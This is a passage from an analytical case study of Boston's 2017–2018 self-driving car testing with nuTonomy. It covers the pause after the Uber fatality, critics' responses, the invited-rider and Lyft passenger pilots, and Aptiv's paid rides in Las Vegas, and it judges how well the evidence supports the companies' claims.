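On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The next day Commissioner Fiandaca said that the city had asked nuTonomy and Optimus Ride to pause their tests on public streets as a precaution. nuTonomy complied, a spokeswoman told Insurance Journal (2018). The template's rules on suspension covered only a company's own crashes, which is perhaps why the city asked the companies to pause instead of ordering them to.

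City and state officials then reviewed both companies' safety measures, including where the cars could drive, according to Boston 25 News' *Self-driving cars back on the streets in Boston's Seaport*. The city's safety document is dated 26 March. By 28 March, when WBZ NewsRadio's *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Back On In Boston* (2018) appeared, the companies had permission to resume testing. The city called the testing "safe and progressive", according to CBS News' *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston*, and kept its existing requirements, such as emergency braking on every car.

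The document mostly summarizes those requirements, then gives the companies' descriptions of their own procedures. It contains no measurements of how quickly safety drivers reacted or how well they paid attention. Early evidence from Arizona suggested that the backup driver had been distracted, so drivers' attention was the most obvious thing to check. Officials may have checked it privately, but the published review gave residents little evidence beyond the companies' own accounts.

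nuTonomy's report for that quarter does not mention the suspension at all. It covers January to March, and describes the company's winter driving, its new track and its work with Aptiv. The city had not explicitly asked for suspensions to be included, but a resident who relied on the quarterly reports would not have known that the cars had been off the streets.

### The critics and the replies

Larry Hanley, president of the Amalgamated Transit Union, opposed testing self-driving cars on city streets. WBUR (2018) reported that he called the tests "reckless and dangerous" and accused officials around the country of giving the cars a "rubber stamp". His members could lose their jobs, but he objected on safety grounds, saying that companies were using the public as crash-test dummies. His complaint is less convincing for Boston than for some other places, because nuTonomy started in an industrial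 park and needed the city's approval for each new area.

Boston's walking and cycling groups were more moderate. MassBike's *Autonomous Vehicle Fatality* (2018), a joint statement with WalkBoston and the coalition Transportation for Massachusetts, said that testing could be safe under the right rules and called the Seaport program "encouraging thus far". The groups wanted state and local governments to enforce a rule that backup drivers must pay attention, and they wanted all testing to be transparent.

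Wendy Landman, WalkBoston's executive director, returned to the first point in June, just after the city approved tests on streets across Boston. "It's hard to pay attention when you're not doing much," she told the Boston Herald, in comments reproduced by WalkBoston (2018). This is probably the most serious criticism of the tests, because as the software improves, drivers take over less often and may have less reason to stay alert. nuTonomy's best answer was the test engineer, whose constant talk gave the driver something to respond to. This was a sensible precaution, but the company published no evidence of how well it worked.

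In its June announcement, the City of Boston said that nuTonomy had "a proven safety record", a stronger claim than the company's disclosed mileage could support. Mayor Walsh promised that the new tests would be "careful and methodical". Smart Cities Dive reported that the cars would have to keep to the speed limit with a trained safety driver at the wheel, and that nuTonomy would have a second person monitoring the system.

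In a blog post, Iagnemma called Boston's roads some of the most "challenging and complex" in the country and wrote that local drivers treat the rules of the road as "mere suggestions". In response to worries about safety, he said that the cars had by then driven in the Seaport for much of the past 18 months, by day and night and in rain, sleet and snow. This experience was a fair reason to let the tests continue with a crew, but nobody could yet answer Landman's question about how well the cars would cope with the rest of the city.

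The company made some effort to win over people who were worried. In the last quarter of 2018, the company and the city invited members of pedestrian, cycling and safety groups to ask questions and ride in the cars.

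## Passenger rides and the Lyft pilot

The original test plan from the City of Boston (2017) had no phase for carrying passengers, but by the fall of 2017 the city had added two for nuTonomy. In Phase C3 the company gave rides to people it had invited, and in Phase C4 passengers hailed its cars through Lyft.

### The partnership with Lyft

nuTonomy and Lyft announced on 6 June 2017 that they would work together, six weeks after the city first let nuTonomy into the Seaport. They hoped to start a pilot in Boston by the end of the year, for which they would need approval from the city and MassDOT, according to WBUR's *Lyft Teams Up With Cambridge Startup To Bring Driverless Ride-Hailing*. A spokeswoman for Mayor Walsh made no promises and said that Boston looked forward to "working through the appropriate process".

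The companies wanted to study the whole trip, from booking and routing to how passengers interacted with the car. Lyft's chief executive, Logan Green, told The Verge that the first stage would be research on "understanding the passenger experience". The companies also planned to put a version of the Lyft app on a console inside the car.

*Lyft to bring autonomous rides to Boston with partnership* (2017) reported Green's long-term vision of a world where "car ownership is optional". Lyft's more immediate aim was to catch up with its main rival, Uber, which was already carrying passengers in self-driving cars. Lyft also had agreements with Waymo and General Motors, but nuTonomy's cars would be the first on its network.

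The partnership gave nuTonomy access to an app that people already used. Wansley, nuTonomy's general counsel, expected that within several years most AV rides would be through ride-sharing services rather than in privately owned cars. This matched the city's preference for shared fleets. Iagnemma said that working with Lyft would help nuTonomy build "the best passenger experience for self-driving cars", according to Automotive Fleet.

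### The rules for carrying passengers

The City of Boston's AV page lists a "Passenger Pilot Test" document for nuTonomy, separate from the test plan. The June 2018 amendment that opened the rest of the city to nuTonomy kept two passenger rules from Phase C4, a restriction on taking payment and a requirement to report on passenger rides. It also allowed "one-off" demonstration rides without notice to the city or MassDOT.

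The city's general approach is clearer from its January 2018 plan for another company, Optimus Ride. Under that plan, Optimus Ride would start with 40 passengers of its own choosing, at least 15% of whom had to be older people or people whose impairments made driving difficult. After the city had reviewed a report on those rides, the company could offer rides to any number of people who worked in or visited the Marine Park. Passengers had to sign a waiver and could ride only in fair weather, although Optimus Ride already had permission to test without passengers at night and in the rain.

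All of Optimus Ride's trips had to be free. The city said it wanted fair access to the technology at an early stage and did not want to confuse the experiment with its existing rules on rides for hire.

Optimus Ride had to report the number of passenger trips, the passengers' home zip codes, a map of typical routes, feedback on the ride, feedback on stopping at the curb, and the email addresses of passengers who agreed to share them. nuTonomy's terms were probably similar, since Iagnemma had used the same six headings in his letter to Commissioner Fiandaca on 30 November 2017. The city wanted the zip codes to see how widely people had been exposed to the technology, and the routes to help it plan the use of its curbs.

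The 15% rule seems to have applied to nuTonomy as well. *Boston Is Putting Driverless Cars Through an Age-Friendly Road Test*, Kiger's 2019 article for the older people's organization AARP, describes the rule as a general condition of the city's pilots. Kris Carter, co-chair of the Mayor's Office of New Urban Mechanics, told Kiger that people who cannot drive "shouldn't be left out of the technology development process". nuTonomy found older and disabled riders through local service organizations.

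### Invited riders in November 2017

The first pilot lasted two weeks in November. Volunteers booked rides through nuTonomy's own app and rode in a loop from the company's office on Drydock Avenue, along Summer Street toward downtown and back on Congress Street, according to WBUR's *2 Boston Companies Move To Put Passengers In Self-Driving Cars*. After each trip, nuTonomy's researchers interviewed the passengers in detail.

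Iagnemma (2017) wrote to Fiandaca that the company had carried 41 passengers. He found it most reassuring that the majority said, without being asked, that they had never felt unsafe. He made a stronger claim to WBUR: "Universally, people felt safe in the cars." That may have been true, since the interviewers could have asked the remaining passengers, but in his letter he said it only of the majority.

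Many passengers called the car "cautious". Some liked this because it made them feel safe, while others grew impatient and wanted the car to be more assertive. Even so, Iagnemma wrote that passengers almost universally compared the car to the best human driver they knew.

Passengers also disagreed about the display inside the car, which showed a live picture of what the software detected and was planning. nuTonomy hoped the display would build trust. Some passengers found it reassuring, but others found it distracting.

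Older passengers looked forward to not depending on another person for transportation. They also liked the idea of a car that would stop exactly where they wanted, because crossing a street to reach a taxi can be tiring. The car had not yet done this for them. Every ride in the pilot began in nuTonomy's office parking lot, and Iagnemma had nothing to report on stopping at the curb.

One visually impaired passenger found the ride smooth and said he had been in human-driven cars that were much less comfortable. He also liked the prospect of riding without a driver, because ride-hailing companies tell drivers when a passenger is blind and the drivers then tend to be overly friendly. He mainly asked for features that would make the car more accessible, which Iagnemma said nuTonomy would explore.

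This passenger was almost certainly Jerry Berrier, because Kiger quotes him making nearly identical remarks. Berrier has been blind since birth. His wish to be left alone is reasonable, but Bryan Reimer of MIT pointed out to Kiger that human drivers also help passengers to the door and with their bags. A robotaxi company would need another way to help passengers who rely on this.

Iagnemma's letter mentions six passengers who were "either visually impaired or senior", but nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2017) for the fourth quarter mentions six seniors and one person with a visual impairment, which suggests seven people. The difference may be that nuTonomy counted Berrier in both groups, since Kiger describes him as being in his 60s.

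The difference matters a little because of the 15% rule. Seven passengers out of 41 is 17%, but six is 14.6%, just short of the requirement. If the rule did apply to nuTonomy, the city does not seem to have objected, since the company started its second pilot within a week.

### The Lyft pilot

The second pilot began on 6 December 2017, six days after Iagnemma's letter. The city had taken four weeks to approve the move into the Seaport that spring, so it either answered much faster this time or had already agreed to both pilots.

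Most Lyft customers could not use the service. According to *Lyft puts driverless cars to work in Boston* (2017), the companies announced that "select Boston passengers" in the Seaport would be matched with nuTonomy's cars when they requested a ride. The main change from the first pilot was that passengers could choose among several routes. A display showed them the car's planned path and the main obstacles around it, and after the ride they filled in a questionnaire about the app and the display. Hawkins (2017) reported in *Lyft is now offering self-driving car trips in Boston* that a safety driver stayed at the wheel.

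nuTonomy called this the first public pilot in the United States between a ride-sharing company and an AV company. Smart Cities Dive pointed out that Uber had started carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in 2016. nuTonomy's claim holds only because Uber was developing its own cars and did not need a partner.

The company also said it wanted to get the public used to self-driving cars and to use people's feedback to "adapt and improve our system" (Hincks, 2017, *You Can Now Hail a Self-Driving Lyft in This U.S. City*). These aims could conflict, because a company that wants to win people over has a reason to choose easy trips and friendly passengers, but it would learn more from difficult trips and skeptics.

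Neither the companies nor the city appears to have published the number of Lyft rides or when they ended. nuTonomy's report for the quarter gives no count, even though the city had asked for one after the first pilot. The pilot may have continued into 2018, since safety drivers were still taking over at the curb for real passengers early that year, though these may not have been Lyft customers. Engadget (2018) reported on 21 June that nuTonomy and Lyft had been carrying passengers "for the past few months", but the City of Boston described the passenger pilot in the past tense in its announcement the same month. The suspension of street testing in March would have interrupted any rides still under way.

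### Slow cars and difficult pickups

nuTonomy published comments from passengers in the two pilots together, without saying which pilot each came from. It chose the comments itself, but it did include criticism.

One passenger felt safe because the car drove "rather cautiously". Another said that knowing there would be people in the car who could take over "would have reduced my anxiety". nuTonomy listed this comment as evidence that the safety driver increased confidence. It also shows a problem for a company that wants to remove the driver, because some of the passengers' trust was in the crew rather than the software.

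Passengers complained mainly that the cars were too slow. One found the ride "a bit more sluggish" than with a human driver, but would probably take such a car for a normal trip when not in a hurry. This may have been partly because nuTonomy's cars kept to Boston's 25 mph speed limit, which many drivers exceed. The company could make its software less hesitant, but could not let the cars speed to satisfy impatient passengers.

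Pickups were harder to fix. nuTonomy acknowledged that finding an exact place for the car and passenger to meet "remains a work in progress". Its software could locate the car more precisely than an ordinary phone can, but this did not help if a delivery truck was parked in the agreed spot. Safety drivers also sometimes had to take over at the curb.

In March 2019 the city applied for $9.9 million in federal money to study this problem in a four-year project with the state, nuTonomy, MIT and the University of Massachusetts. The application, *The Future of the Curb*, explains that drivers and passengers who cannot find each other now sort it out with "a phone call, a text message, or a shout". Without a driver to contact, the car and the street would have to help passengers and cars find each other. The partners proposed a digital record of the city's curbs, including parking rules and access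 ramps, that AVs could use to find a suitable place to stop.

Boston already had more than 100,000 ride-hailing trips a day, or more than one pickup every second on average. A badly chosen stop could block a bike lane, a crosswalk or a wheelchair ramp, so where cars stopped affected many people who would never ride in a robotaxi.

### How far the passengers' reactions can be trusted

A small group is enough to find problems with comfort. If several of 41 people find a display distracting, the designers have learned something useful, even if they cannot tell what share of the public would agree. Interviews suited this purpose because passengers could explain what bothered them.

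Estimating how common a reaction is takes more people. Even if all 41 passengers felt safe, as Iagnemma told WBUR, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 41, or about 7%, for the share of similar passengers who might have felt unsafe.

Even that calculation applies only to people like the volunteers. Iagnemma conceded that all of them had chosen to be among the first to try an autonomous ride, and that their answers might reflect some "early adopter enthusiasm." This was especially likely among the six seniors, so we can learn little about other older people from their answers. According to the City of Boston, a 2017 survey of more than 2,400 people in the Boston area found that those under 45 were almost twice as likely to adopt the technology as those over 66.

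Passengers are also poor judges of safety. They can tell when a car brakes too hard, but not how often the software would fail over thousands of miles, and a crew was there to prevent the worst failures. Their comments are evidence that the rides felt safe, but a dangerous car could get the same comments if it drove smoothly for a few minutes.

nuTonomy went too far when it wrote that the pilots "confirmed our belief" that Bostonians would be interested in a fully autonomous ride-hailing service. The people who rode had volunteered or opted in, and under the city's rules they were very probably not paying. Their enthusiasm could not show how many people would choose a robotaxi over a bus, a bicycle or an ordinary Lyft, or what they would pay for it.

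### Paid rides in Las Vegas

Aptiv, nuTonomy's owner, could test demand better in Las Vegas, where it also worked with Lyft and passengers paid for their rides. nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2018) for the fourth quarter lists more than 25,000 of these rides. The total had passed 75,000 by January 2020, according to Aptiv's *Application to Test Automated Driving Systems on Public Ways in Massachusetts* (2020).

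Aptiv also ran the Las Vegas service on a larger scale. It had 30 cars there by March 2019, while nuTonomy had five in Boston in mid-2018. In 2020 it drove up to 16 hours a day in Las Vegas, compared with up to 40 hours a week in Boston. nuTonomy (2018) announced a partnership with the car-rental company Hertz, which would help run the Las Vegas fleet and might later do the same in Boston.

Passengers in Las Vegas gave their rides an average of 4.95 stars out of 5 in late 2018. If they could give only whole stars, at least about 95% of the ratings were five stars. Las Vegas produced much more passenger feedback than Boston, but the average is hard to interpret because Aptiv did not publish the average for human-driven Lyft rides in the same area, and people often give five stars to any ride that goes normally. Unlike the Boston interviews, the ratings also do not show what passengers disliked.

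The Las Vegas service also avoided part of Boston's pickup problem. At the end of 2018, its cars served 37 set places, including the convention center and city hall, so Aptiv could check each one in advance. The 75,000 rides are good evidence that people would pay to ride in a self-driving car between such places, but weaker evidence for Boston. Passengers there would want to get in and out on crowded streets, and the city had not let nuTonomy test what they would pay.
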